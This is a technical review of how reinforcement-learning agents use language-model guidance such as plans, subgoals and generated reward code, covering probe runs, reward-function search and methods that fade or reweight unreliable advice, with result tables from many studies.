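The 12.3-point gain from hints on the hardest task is uncertain. It shrank to 1.7 points when hints came every ten steps. When both kinds of agent also received the text of the instruction, the gain was 4.5 points, with success rates of 15.9% without hints and 20.4% with them. Jain and Grossmann report one success rate for each setting and no spread between runs, so chance may explain some of these differences.

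They also tried subgoals as hints, such as "go next to the object". Even perfect subgoals didn't help on the easiest task. This doesn't contradict the results for partial subgoal plans, because the task has only one step, so the subgoal added little to the goal itself, and the agent received no reward for reaching it. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues likewise found that on their harder tasks, seeing subgoals was not enough without a reward for reaching them.

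### Plans that learning can correct

Some plans have the right steps but get the physical details wrong. Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called LLM-TALE for this situation. GPT-4o breaks a robot's task into picking up and moving objects, and lists different ways to do each. A simple controller moves the gripper in a straight line towards the planned position, and the agent learns a correction:

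action = planned movement + learned correction

The agent also learns which of the listed ways works best. It chooses option i with a probability proportional to

e^(βVᵢ) × cᵢ

where Vᵢ is the return it expects from that option, β sets how strongly it prefers high returns, and cᵢ shrinks each time it picks the option. For example, if two options have values of 0.8 and 0.2, β is 5 and neither has been tried, the agent picks the better one 95% of the time. As c falls for that option, the other gets more chances, which protects the agent from giving up on it too early.

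One task was to put an open box into a cupboard without spilling its contents. GPT-4o proposed gripping the box from the top or the side, and placing it upright or lying down. It had no information about the penalty for tilting the box. After about 50,000 steps in simulation, the agent had learned to grip the box from the side and place it upright. On a real robot, the trained policy succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, while the plan on its own always failed because the arm hit the cupboard.

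Luijkx and colleagues tested the system on six simulated tasks with three seeds each. In most comparisons, it learned faster than both a method given 25 good demonstrations and agents trained on reward code written by a language model. On the peg insertion task, the PPO version did worse than the method given demonstrations.

The agent could adjust a movement or choose a different grip, but it could not change the sequence of steps, which GPT-4o got right in these tasks. If the plan had told the robot to pick up the wrong object, the controller would have kept pulling the gripper towards it. Luijkx and colleagues also reward the agent for being close to the planned position and, unlike in potential-based shaping, do not deduct that reward later. They rely on a much larger reward for success to keep the agent from settling for the reward for being close.

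### How the faults compare

The studies use different tasks and learners, so the sizes of the effects aren't directly comparable. The most harmful fault was a wrong subgoal that the agent had to follow and that was never corrected during training. Missing steps and random errors mostly just slowed learning, unless the missing skill was hard to discover by chance. None of these researchers used a verifier to correct false steps in a language model's plan, then shaped the rewards of otherwise identical agents with each version. Jain and Grossmann's comparison with perfect hints comes closest, and the value of correct advice in it varied widely between tasks.

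| Study | Fault | Form of guidance | Effect on speed | Effect on final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhambri and colleagues | Action-level plan doesn't reach the goal | Potential-based rewards | No gain | No gain |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Plan has one subgoal of four or five | Potential-based rewards, less random exploration | Faster than no plan, slower than a complete plan | Better than no plan |
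| Kadkol and Wong | One skill replaced by random actions | Starting values and guided exploration | About 0.5 million steps for most faults, much longer for the box search | Return near 0.9 in most cases |
| Kadkol and Wong | Two skills replaced by random actions | Starting values and guided exploration | 1 to 1.5 million steps for most pairs | High for most pairs, near 0.6 for the slowest |
| Kadkol and Wong | One skill replaced by random actions | Copied actions and guided exploration | Good start, then a collapse | 0.4 to 0.7 after 2 million steps |
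| Lu and colleagues | 25% of item names always wrong | Subgoals the agent must follow | Not measured | 9%, against 56% with intact subgoals and 28% with none |
| Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues | 24% of subgoals wrong, varying by level | Small bonus for each subgoal | Faster than with fewer errors, in one task | No loss reported in that task |
| Gu and colleagues | Some subgoals misled by dead ends | Potential-based rewards on recorded data | Faster than without shaping | 55%, against 17% without shaping |
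| Jain and Grossmann | About a quarter of hints not the best action | Extra input the agent can ignore | 1.2 to 9 times as fast to 50% success on the two easier tasks | 29.5% on the hardest task, against 17.2% without hints and 42.1% with perfect ones |
| Luijkx and colleagues | Right steps, unworkable physical details | Planned movements with learned corrections | Faster than most alternatives | 14 of 15 attempts on a real robot, against none for the plan alone |

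## Can short training runs replace a verifier?

Someone who has no domain model can still test guidance by training an agent with it in a short probe run, then keeping, revising or discarding it. They should judge the guidance by how often the agent completes the task rather than by shaping reward, because an agent can collect a lot of shaping reward without completing the task.

The idea comes from *Eureka*, in which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write candidate reward code for simulated robots, trained an agent with each candidate, and asked GPT-4 to revise the one whose agent did best on the true task. After up to 400 candidates per task, the rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

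### A search with four candidates

Wang and colleagues tried a much smaller search. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a description of the task and wrote a reward function, and a PPO agent trained with it for 500 episodes. If the agent succeeded at least 95% of the time, they kept the function. Otherwise they gave the language model its code, the success rate, the average reward and a diagnosis, and it wrote a new version. After at most three of these short runs, they trained a new agent from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

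A program produced the diagnosis from two main rules. If the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, it warned that the agent might be collecting bonuses instead of doing the task. If both were below 0.1, it warned that the shaping might be too weak.

In one run in the eight-by-eight DoorKey room, the first version of the reward code gave the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 per step for holding the key. It reached 29% success in its probe. The second version dropped the bonus for holding the key and rewarded the agent for getting further across the room, which raised success to 67%. Larger bonuses raised it to 78%. The last version removed the rewards for exploring and added a penalty for staying in one place, and the agent trained with it reached 99%.

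The procedure ends with a revision, so no probe tested that last version. If the revision had introduced a mistake, the researchers would have found out only after the full training run.

They tested the method in 13 environments, mostly with ten random seeds. These are the success rates on the nine grid tasks:

| Task | No shaping | Unrevised code | Revised code | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
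| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

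The gains were largest in the bigger DoorKey room and in KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key in one room to reach an object in another. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without shaping. Both tasks mostly involve finding the way to a goal, so there are few subgoals to reward, and the agents sometimes reached the goal without help. In the small DoorKey room, unrevised code hurt performance on a task that agents learn anyway.

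The other four environments were simulated robots. Unrevised code raised success on a simple reaching task from 65% to 77%, and revising it gave no further gain. On a harder reaching task, revised code raised success from 6.5% to 12.8%. On a running task and a hopping task, neither version of the code reliably beat the environment's own reward.

### How reward code goes wrong

Wang and colleagues found two common faults. The more damaging was a small reward that the agent could collect at every step. One function for the larger DoorKey room gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time.

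Walking in circles was probably the best policy under that reward, so more training would make the agent better at it. An agent that walks around a small square, taking three steps forward for every turn, earns 0.015 per action on average, which adds up to about 0.015 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1.5 over a long episode. If it instead reaches the goal on its 25th action, the goal is worth at most 0.99²⁴ = 0.79. Even if all 25 actions were steps forward, they would add only 0.44, for a total of 1.23.

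The other common fault was misreading the environment's interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward. Some functions used the wrong numbers, and others tried to read information that the environment doesn't provide. When a later prompt described the whole interface, every function the researchers tested passed an automatic check for such errors. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to help.

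Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but reward code has no such guarantee because it can return any number at any step. Even a one-time bonus or a penalty for standing still can change the best policy. The designer could instead ask the language model for a potential, as PRM4RL does, and have a fixed program compute the reward. A short training run would then only have to test whether the potential speeds up learning.

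### How much the revisions contributed

Revised code had several advantages over unrevised code. The language model got more attempts, a list of common mistakes to avoid, and feedback from training. The whole procedure also used more episodes. Wang and colleagues ran further experiments to separate these:

| Method | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised code | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Unrevised code, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
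| Revision using only success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision using these numbers and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Best of three unrevised functions | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with the full diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training made no difference in DoorKey but helped a lot in KeyCorridor. Without the list of mistakes, revision did much worse on both tasks. The list includes advice, such as not giving a bonus at every step, that would have been just as useful in the first prompt. Adding the diagnosis to the list seemed to help a little more, but the differences of 10 and 16 points could be due to chance.

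In the best-of-three method, the language model writes three separate functions and revises none of them. Each gets a probe of 500 episodes, and the best one goes into full training. Best-of-three came within about five points of the full method in DoorKey and matched it at 24.3% in UnlockPickup. It was 27 points behind in KeyCorridor, but the results there varied so much that even this gap isn't statistically clear.

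A stricter comparison gave the language model a fuller prompt from the start, with the complete interface and the same advice about mistakes. The revised and unrevised conditions then shared the same first function and random seed. The researchers did this with three language models:

| Model | Task | Unrevised | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
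| Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

With Haiku, the gain from revision fell from 39 points to 15 in DoorKey, and a 55-point gain in KeyCorridor became a 6-point loss. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

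That doesn't show that revision is useless. Opus 5 improved in KeyCorridor on four of the ten seeds and tied on the other six. Even if revision had no effect, four differences would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so this test couldn't have reached significance however large the improvements were. The stronger models' first functions also needed less correction, and DeepSeek's already solved DoorKey almost every time.

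Another version used the same budget for a search without a diagnosis. The language model wrote two functions and revised the better one twice. Each function had a probe of 375 episodes, and the best of the four went into full training. This search reached 98.4% in DoorKey and 61.7% in KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis and revision with the same prompt. These differences aren't statistically clear either, but they are no evidence that diagnosis is better than simply comparing candidates.

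### False alarms and unstable results

The diagnosis can also do harm. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule for misdirected reward, average success over three runs in KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. They concluded that the rule had raised false alarms there. Early in training, an agent that is learning well can also have a high reward and a low success rate, because it has learned to find the key but not to finish the task. The warning then leads the language model to rewrite a reward function that would have worked with more training.

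On the running and hopping tasks, the false alarms were systematic because these tasks have no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning after every probe, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced the rule with one that checked whether returns were rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but didn't lead to reliable gains. On the hopping task, agents without shaping reached a return of 882 when they trained for as many episodes as the original method used in total, while agents with revised rewards reached 525.

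The KeyCorridor results warrant particular caution. The main experiment reached 86.7% success, but smaller repeats with the same standard settings averaged between 35% and 71%. One repeat reached 55%, and success rose to 87% when the researchers removed text descriptions of events, such as opening a door, from the reward function's input. They suspect these descriptions had led the language model to write overly specific rules.

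### Why testing several candidates works

A poor result may come from a bad reward function or from bad luck in training. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues trained 25 agents, one for each combination of five reward functions and five random seeds. If the function matters most, agents with the same function should get similar results whatever the seed.

In the larger DoorKey room, the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variance, with an interval from 66% to 100%. The training seed accounted for almost none. In KeyCorridor, the function's share was 50%, but the interval was wide, from 0% to 90%. The estimated share was 19% in the simple reaching task and 7% in the hopping task, also with wide intervals.

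When the function matters this much, a single training run says a lot about it, and a designer can improve the result by trying other functions. In DoorKey, functions mostly either worked or failed, so we can treat the 58.3% success rate as the chance that a new one works. The chance that at least one of three works is then

1 − (1 − 0.583)³ = 0.93

which is very close to the 92.3% that the best-of-three method achieved. The same calculation for KeyCorridor gives 67%, somewhat above the actual 60.1%. Probes there were probably less reliable at finding the best function, and some functions worked only part of the time.

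On the hopping task, by contrast, if a designer compares two functions after one run each, the difference may be mostly luck. Running more seeds per function would help, but each test would take more compute.

### When to stop a probe, and whether to trust the winner

A probe has to be long enough for good guidance to be distinguishable from bad. Wang and colleagues compared probes of 300, 500 and 800 episodes, with three runs each. In DoorKey, final success was 67% with 300 episodes, because one run failed completely, and close to 100% with 500 or 800. In KeyCorridor, it was 49%, 40% and 100%, respectively. Three runs are very few for a task with such unstable results, but they suggest that 500 episodes is sometimes too short.

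A program can divide the training time among candidate reward functions as results come in, rather than fixing the length of each run in advance. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward function as a multi-armed bandit problem, like deciding which of several slot machines to play. Each candidate has its own agent. At every turn, the program picks one agent, trains it for about a hundredth of a normal run, and measures its performance on the task's own reward. Promising candidates get more turns, but the others still get some, because a function that does well early can stop improving later.

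With a budget of 15 normal training runs, this method earned 56% more task reward on average than training every candidate for the same time. It also wastes less training, because the winning agent keeps what it has learned, whereas Wang and colleagues discard their probe agents. Strategies that settled on one candidate early did worse on average than ones that kept exploring. Zhang and colleagues note that the first set of candidates may contain no good function, in which case their program prompts the language model for a new set.

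Repeated revision has a similar problem, because a new version can be worse than the old one. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards from separate modules and returns to the previous set if every new version falls too far below the best result so far. On a task where two robot hands throw and catch an object, Eureka's results dropped sharply after a strong first round, while MLREF's stayed stable. Simplified versions of MLREF often chose rewards that scored well during the search but did worse in the final test. This can happen whenever a program picks the highest of many noisy scores, because the winner may have been lucky. A second test with new random seeds would help catch this.

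The search still used 81 training runs of 3,000 epochs per task, about 12 times as much training as one final run of 20,000 epochs.

### Testing plans by carrying them out

The same approach works for plans. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) tested it in CrafText, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood". The language model Qwen2.5 14B wrote up to 20 alternative plans per instruction. The agent saw one step of a plan at a time and had to decide for itself when the step was done. It was rewarded only for completing the whole instruction and received no shaping rewards.

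After training the agent on these plans, the researchers tested ten plans at a time by running the agent on each one with 50 random seeds. They then fine-tuned the language model to prefer the plans that had succeeded more often, and trained the agent again on the plans the model now ranked highest.

This many runs are necessary because the world is random, so a single run gives almost no information about how good a plan is. In one example, the success rates of plans for the same instruction ranged from 68% to 86%. With 50 runs per plan, the standard error of the difference between those two rates is about 8 percentage points, so even this 18-point gap is only a little over twice the error.

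On instructions with one goal, success rose from 34% after the first cycle to 43% after the second. Agents that received only the instruction reached 10% to 19%, and agents with plans written by people reached 56% to 65%. On instructions with several goals, success rose from about 6% to 21%, compared with 8% for agents without plans and 43% for those with plans written by people.

Some of this improvement came from the second cycle's additional training. Volovikova and colleagues therefore compared three versions after the same five billion steps:

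| Use of the test results | Training instructions with several goals | New combinations of goals |
|---|---|---|
| None, plans stay the same | 30% | 11% |
| Discard plans with low scores | 34% | 10% |
| Fine-tune the language model | 36% | 17% |

Discarding weak plans helped a little on the training instructions but not on new ones. Fine-tuning helped on both, perhaps because the language model learned something about which kinds of plan work. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs for this comparison, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

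The tests also depend on the agent's skill, so a correct plan gets a low score if the agent can't yet carry out one of its steps. Volovikova and colleagues acknowledge that when learning stalls, they can't tell whether the plans are at fault, for example because of a missing prerequisite, or whether the agent hasn't learned enough. A symbolic verifier can find a missing prerequisite without involving the agent.

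### What probes cost

Three probes of 500 episodes before a full run of 3,000 add

(3 × 500) ÷ 3,000 = 50%

to the number of training episodes. The share of environment steps may be higher, since a successful episode ends early and a failed one continues until time runs out. By comparison, the language model costs very little. In the experiment with three models, Wang and colleagues estimate a total of $9.49 for 462 responses.

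The extra training can pay for itself by avoiding failed runs. Suppose a designer keeps starting again until an agent works, and we treat each success rate as the chance that it does. The average number of episodes per working agent is then the cost of one attempt divided by that chance:

| Task | Unrevised code, no probes | Best of three | Diagnosis and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 3,000 ÷ 0.583 = 5,146 | 4,500 ÷ 0.923 = 4,875 | 4,500 ÷ 0.976 = 4,611 |
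| KeyCorridor | 3,000 ÷ 0.312 = 9,615 | 4,500 ÷ 0.601 = 7,488 | 4,500 ÷ 0.867 = 5,190 |

In DoorKey, probes save about 5% to 10% of the episodes. They save more in KeyCorridor, where a new function is more likely to fail, although the figure for revision there depends on the unstable 86.7%. With a language model whose first function works 99.5% of the time, as DeepSeek's did in DoorKey, three probes would mostly be wasted. The rule that ends the search at 95% never ended a DeepSeek run early, because even functions that led to near-perfect results after 3,000 episodes stayed below 95% in a probe of 500.

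Building a domain model mainly takes human time. In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) estimate that writing a PDDL domain from scratch takes hours, while correcting a draft by GPT-4 takes a few minutes. The drafts for simple tasks always led to a plan, but in a more complex task about changing a tyre, four of five drafts made the goal unreachable. Newer systems automate more of the repair, but in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) still describe writing domains by hand as slow work that requires expertise. Their system stops its repairs once a planner can solve one practice problem, which doesn't guarantee that all the rules are right.

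Once the file exists, a program can check any number of plans against it with almost no computing time, whereas every new task needs new probes. If the file takes three hours to write and each task needs three ten-minute probes, the two approaches take the same total time after six tasks. An hour of a person's time usually costs far more than an hour of computing, so probes may remain cheaper beyond six tasks. For a robot that has to train in the real world, the file could easily be cheaper.

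Probes and domain models also catch different mistakes. A probe uses the real environment, so it can reveal a wrong rule in a PDDL file or a completion detector that never fires. But the only sign is a low success rate, so the designer still has to find the cause.

### When no candidate succeeds

A short training run can't rank candidate functions if none of them succeeds, because picking the best of three that all score zero is the same as choosing at random. In BlockedUnlockPickup, where the agent also has to move a ball away from the door before opening it, no method in Wang and colleagues' experiments had a success rate above 0.8%, even after full training. Results were no better in MultiRoom, which has six rooms in a row.

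A probe with no successes doesn't prove that the guidance is bad either. Suppose an agent with useful guidance starts out with a 0.1% chance of success per episode. The chance that it never succeeds in a probe of 500 episodes is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, so the designer would probably discard the guidance. Over 3,000 episodes, the chance of no success falls to 5%, and a few early successes might be enough for the agent to start learning.

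Longer probes are one solution, but in a hard task they may have to be nearly as long as the full training run. Another is to measure partial progress, such as how often the agent picks up the key or opens the door, which lets the designer compare candidates before any agent has reached the goal. The program should take these counts from the environment, not from the reward function it is testing. The designer also has to know which steps matter, and that knowledge is much of what a domain model would contain.

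## Can the learner be protected from bad advice?

A designer who can't check the guidance and learns little from probe runs can still use it in training and limit its effect on the agent. Potential-based shaping uses a reward formula that cancels whatever the guidance adds, even if the potentials change. Other methods accept advice in any form and control its weight, which may shrink on a schedule or depend on the agent's performance or the language model's confidence.

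### Advice that fades

Much advice doesn't come as a potential. An expert may simply want to reward certain moves, such as every step to the right. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), in which a program turns such rewards into a potential while the agent trains. If e(s, a) is the expert's reward and β is a learning rate, the program updates the potential at every step:

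Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−e(s, a) + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)]

The agent's shaping reward is the look-ahead formula, γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues believed this reward would leave the best policy unchanged if Φ started at zero, but they tested it only with good advice.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the argument. As with other look-ahead advice, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s, a), but Φ here is the current potential, not the initial one. Once Φ settles, the bracket in the formula averages zero and the shaping reward averages e(s, a), so the method ends up adding a plain bonus.

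Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a grid of four cells with γ = 0.3. Reaching the goal earned 1, and a bad expert also gave 1 for each move away from it. An agent next to the goal can enter it for a reward of 1, or step away and back forever for 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1.10. Over 50 runs, agents with DPBA failed to learn the best route, even with more exploration. The researchers could restore the best policy by adding the current potential Φ back whenever the agent compared actions. But then even good advice slowed learning. It kept pushing the potentials down, so the program added back a more negative number than it had used for shaping earlier, which made the recommended action look worse.

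Their own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its values Q from the task's reward, learns Φ separately from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches zero after C episodes. Until then, the advice steers the agent towards useful experience, with less influence each episode. After that, the agent learns without it and can find the best policy if it keeps exploring and has enough training left.

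In the four-cell grid, PIES agents learned the best route with either expert, and good advice made them slightly faster. Good advice helped more in a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole, but the researchers didn't test bad advice there. They also chose C to suit the advice. Of the four values they tried in the small grid, the lowest (5) worked best with bad advice and the highest (50) with good advice. A designer with an unchecked plan doesn't know whether its advice is good, so they can't choose C this way.

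### What the agent loses while the advice fades

Suppose a program multiplies the weight of false guidance by 0.99 after each episode. The weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 episodes and to 0.7% after 500. Over the whole run, the guidance has about as much total influence as it would in 100 episodes at full weight, which seems a small setback if the agent trains for 3,000 episodes.

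The damage can be much greater, because even a small weight may determine what the agent does. Under a rule like the one in PIES, the agent follows false advice whenever the advice's weighted value is larger than the difference the agent sees between the right and wrong actions. If the advice is worth 1 and the right action is better by 0.1, the agent follows the advice for 230 episodes. An agent that has never found the goal sees no difference between the actions, so even 0.7% of the advice's original weight is enough to make it choose the wrong one.

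By then the agent may also have stopped exploring. Suppose all its actions are random at first, and the random share shrinks by 0.5% per episode, to 8% after 500 episodes. The agent has five possible actions at each step, and to leave the false route it must take three particular ones in a row that the advice opposes. The chance of doing so at random is 1 in 125 at the start and about 1 in 230,000 by episode 500. The designer could avoid this by increasing exploration again as the advice fades.

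### Advice that experience overwrites

Guidance can also fade without a schedule. Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics*, had GPT-4 write a few examples of a state, an action and its estimated value. A program fitted the agent's value network to these examples before training, so that each estimate became

q̂(s, a) = q(s, a) + h(s, a)

where h is the language model's contribution. The agent then trained on the task's own reward with TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions such as how hard to push.

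Wu analysed what happens when the language model hallucinates a wrong value. If the value is too high, the agent explores for longer, as it would with any inflated starting estimate. Underestimating a bad action does no harm and even reduces the exploration needed. Underestimating the best action matters only if another action then ranks higher. In that case, the agent needs to come across a successful run that includes the best action, or get better guidance.

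Wu also proved that the estimates converge, for any bounded error, after a number of samples of the order of

(|S|² ÷ 2ε²) × ln(2|S||A| ÷ δ)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the error allowed at the end and δ is the chance of failure. With 100 states, five actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5 million. The estimates converge to the best values for the transitions the agent has collected, so if none of them reaches the goal, the agent can forget the false guidance and still not know where to go.

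In a test with a swinging pendulum, Wu gave the agent values that favoured letting it hang still, although the task was to hold it upright. The agent recovered whether the bad values came at the start, during training, after convergence or every 10,000 steps, but an agent given the same advice as a plain reward bonus did not. The pendulum task gives a reward at every step, so the agent could quickly learn that the advice was wrong. Wu didn't compare the method with potential-based shaping, which also preserves the best policy.

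Useful values sped up learning in other tasks. On a hopping robot, TD3 converged after an average of 269,000 steps with guidance and 474,000 without, over ten runs. A follow-up, *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024), reports a 254% improvement over the best reward-shaping method that used a language model, on four simulated robot tasks. Most of the language models tested wrote correct heuristic functions, so this is evidence that good guidance helps, not that the learner is protected from bad guidance.

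### Learning how much weight to give

A fixed schedule treats good and bad advice alike. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the weight instead. If r is the task's reward and f is the shaping reward, the agent receives

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

where z is a neural network that can give every state and action a different weight, including a negative one.

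This involves two nested optimisations, and the program alternates between them. The inner one trains the policy to earn as much r̃ as possible. The outer one adjusts the weights z so that the resulting policy earns as much of the true reward r as possible. The outer step requires an estimate of how the policy would change if the weights changed, and Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first feeds the weights to the policy as an input, so that the effect can be computed directly. The second works out how the weights affected the latest policy update, and the third also tracks their effect on earlier updates.

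They tested the three approximations in Cart Pole, with 20 runs per method. The agent received a reward of −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. To make the shaping harmful, they subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent pushed the cart in the direction that would straighten the pole. Agents that received this penalty directly, or through DPBA, dropped the pole early throughout training. With learned weights and continuous actions, agents kept the pole up for about 130 steps using the first approximation and about 180 using the other two. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the penalty for a correct push into a reward.

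Shaping was harmful everywhere in this test, so a single learned weight worked even better than a separate weight for each situation. Separate weights did best when shaping helped with the pole leaning right and hurt with it leaning left. That mixed case is closer to a language model's plan, in which some steps are right and others wrong.

Cart Pole is a favourable case, however. The agent can only push in two directions, so reversing bad advice makes it good. If a plan sends an agent to the wrong key, a negative weight can only discourage it from going there. The outer optimisation also needs some true reward, because its update multiplies the effect of each weight by the expected return from the task. The pole falls in nearly every early episode of Cart Pole, which gives the update a signal, but in DoorKey the return stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so the weights don't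 change before then.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, use a simpler rule with one weight. They train two policies side by side, one on the guidance alone and one on

(1 + α)r + f

The weight α rises when the second policy does worse on the true task than the first, which follows only the guidance, and falls when the second does better. The aim is for the second policy to do at least as well as the first. Lee and colleagues don't guarantee that it will be the best possible policy.

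The researchers had 12 graduate students write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two of the rewards had a sign error and rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet. Scores were scaled so that 1 is the result with the benchmark's own expert reward. Across the 12 rewards, the method scored 0.94, compared with 0.44 for training on the guidance alone. Potential-based shaping scored zero, although it preserves the best policy. But the researchers used the students' rewards directly as potentials, and a reward for the current step may be a poor measure of how promising a state is. If the guidance is so bad that neither policy ever opens the cabinet, both score zero on the task and nothing raises α.

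### Mixing guidance with the agent's own experience

In *MIRA*, Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) keep the language model's suggestions in a memory that the agent can improve. The memory is a graph of subgoals, each linked to short stretches of behaviour that should achieve it. The language model fills the memory before training. When the agent finds a better way to reach a subgoal, its own actions replace the suggestion, and the program deletes most entries that go unused for 100 episodes. If the memory gives no useful guidance for several episodes in a row, the program queries the language model again and discards answers that aren't consistent enough across repeated queries.

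The guidance changes the agent's estimated advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average action in that state. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Before the agent has found any reward, the estimates are close to zero or mostly noise, so MIRA uses

Ã = ηA + ξU

where A is the usual estimate, η and ξ are weights, and U measures how well the agent's step matches the memory. U is the product of the confidence in the stored entry, its estimated reward, the similarity of the two steps and the similarity of their subgoals. For example, if these are 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, U is 0.28. With ξ = 0.5, the step gets an advantage of 0.14 even if A is zero.

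The convergence argument assumes that A and U are bounded, that ξ falls to zero while η rises to 1, and that each PPO update changes the policy only slightly. MIRA's updates then approach those of plain PPO, so in the long run MIRA would leave unchanged any policy that plain PPO would leave unchanged. Such a policy can still be bad. An agent that never finds the goal has zero advantage everywhere, so PPO doesn't change its policy.

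*Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter companion paper by Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), uses A + ξU and argues that U becomes negligible as A becomes more reliable. A more reliable A isn't enough unless ξ also falls, because once a policy is nearly optimal, its actions are about as good as its average, so A is close to zero and a constant U would matter more.

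In DoorKey, Nourzad and Joe-Wong gave every MIRA agent the same initial memory and varied the number of queries allowed during training:

| Agent | Queries during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | – | 0.009 |
| MIRA | 0 | 0.295 |
| MIRA | 10 | 0.902 |
| MIRA | 20 | 0.910 |

A few timely queries helped far more than the initial suggestions alone. In a version of DoorKey with distracting objects, Bhambri and colleagues' shaping method learned faster than MIRA at first but levelled off at a lower return.

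Nourzad and Joe-Wong also tested unreliable guidance by switching to a different language model and turning off the agreement check. The agent converged more slowly and its final return dropped slightly. But they made this change only late in training, when the agent already had a good policy and a full memory. Using different language models from the start had a larger effect. Agents trained with Gemma 3's suggestions, which included checking the door after every pickup, did poorly. Nourzad and Joe-Wong acknowledge that misleading initial suggestions can slow learning.

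### Does confidence show when advice is right?

Ideally, the agent would follow the language model only when the model is right. In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) use the model's uncertainty as a proxy for whether it is right. Their system, ULPS, uses BERT, a small language model, to predict the next action from a text description of the room. They trained BERT on solutions from A*, a search algorithm that finds shortest routes.

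At every step, the program runs BERT eight times with a random tenth of its units switched off and averages the predictions. It then computes the entropy H of this average, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one action and 1 means that all actions are equally likely. The agent draws its action from

P = (1 − H) × P_model + H × P_agent

so a confident model has nearly full control, and an unsure one leaves the choice to the PPO agent.

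The test was a version of UnlockPickup with separate rewards for the key, the door and the goal. The success rates cover 1,000 training episodes:

| Method | 4×4 room | 8×8 room |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.9% | 0% |
| Control passes from model to agent on a fixed schedule | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| Model without the repeated runs | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| ULPS | 99.9% | 99.7% |

All results come from a single random seed. In the smaller room, ULPS failed once in 1,000 episodes. PPO made its first update after 50 episodes, so the system succeeded almost every time even before the agent had learned anything. The result therefore mostly measures how well BERT copied A*. BERT chose the same action as A* in 99.17% of states, so there was very little bad advice to protect the agent from.

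Bhatta and colleagues also measured whether confidence matched accuracy. They sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The average gap was 0.20 (20 percentage points), worse than the 0.15 they list for an earlier system, although ULPS did better on their other two measures. If a model is right 99% of the time, its confidence can be too high by less than one point on average, so nearly all of the gap must come from confidence that was too low. Such a model hands over control more often than necessary, which is fairly harmless.

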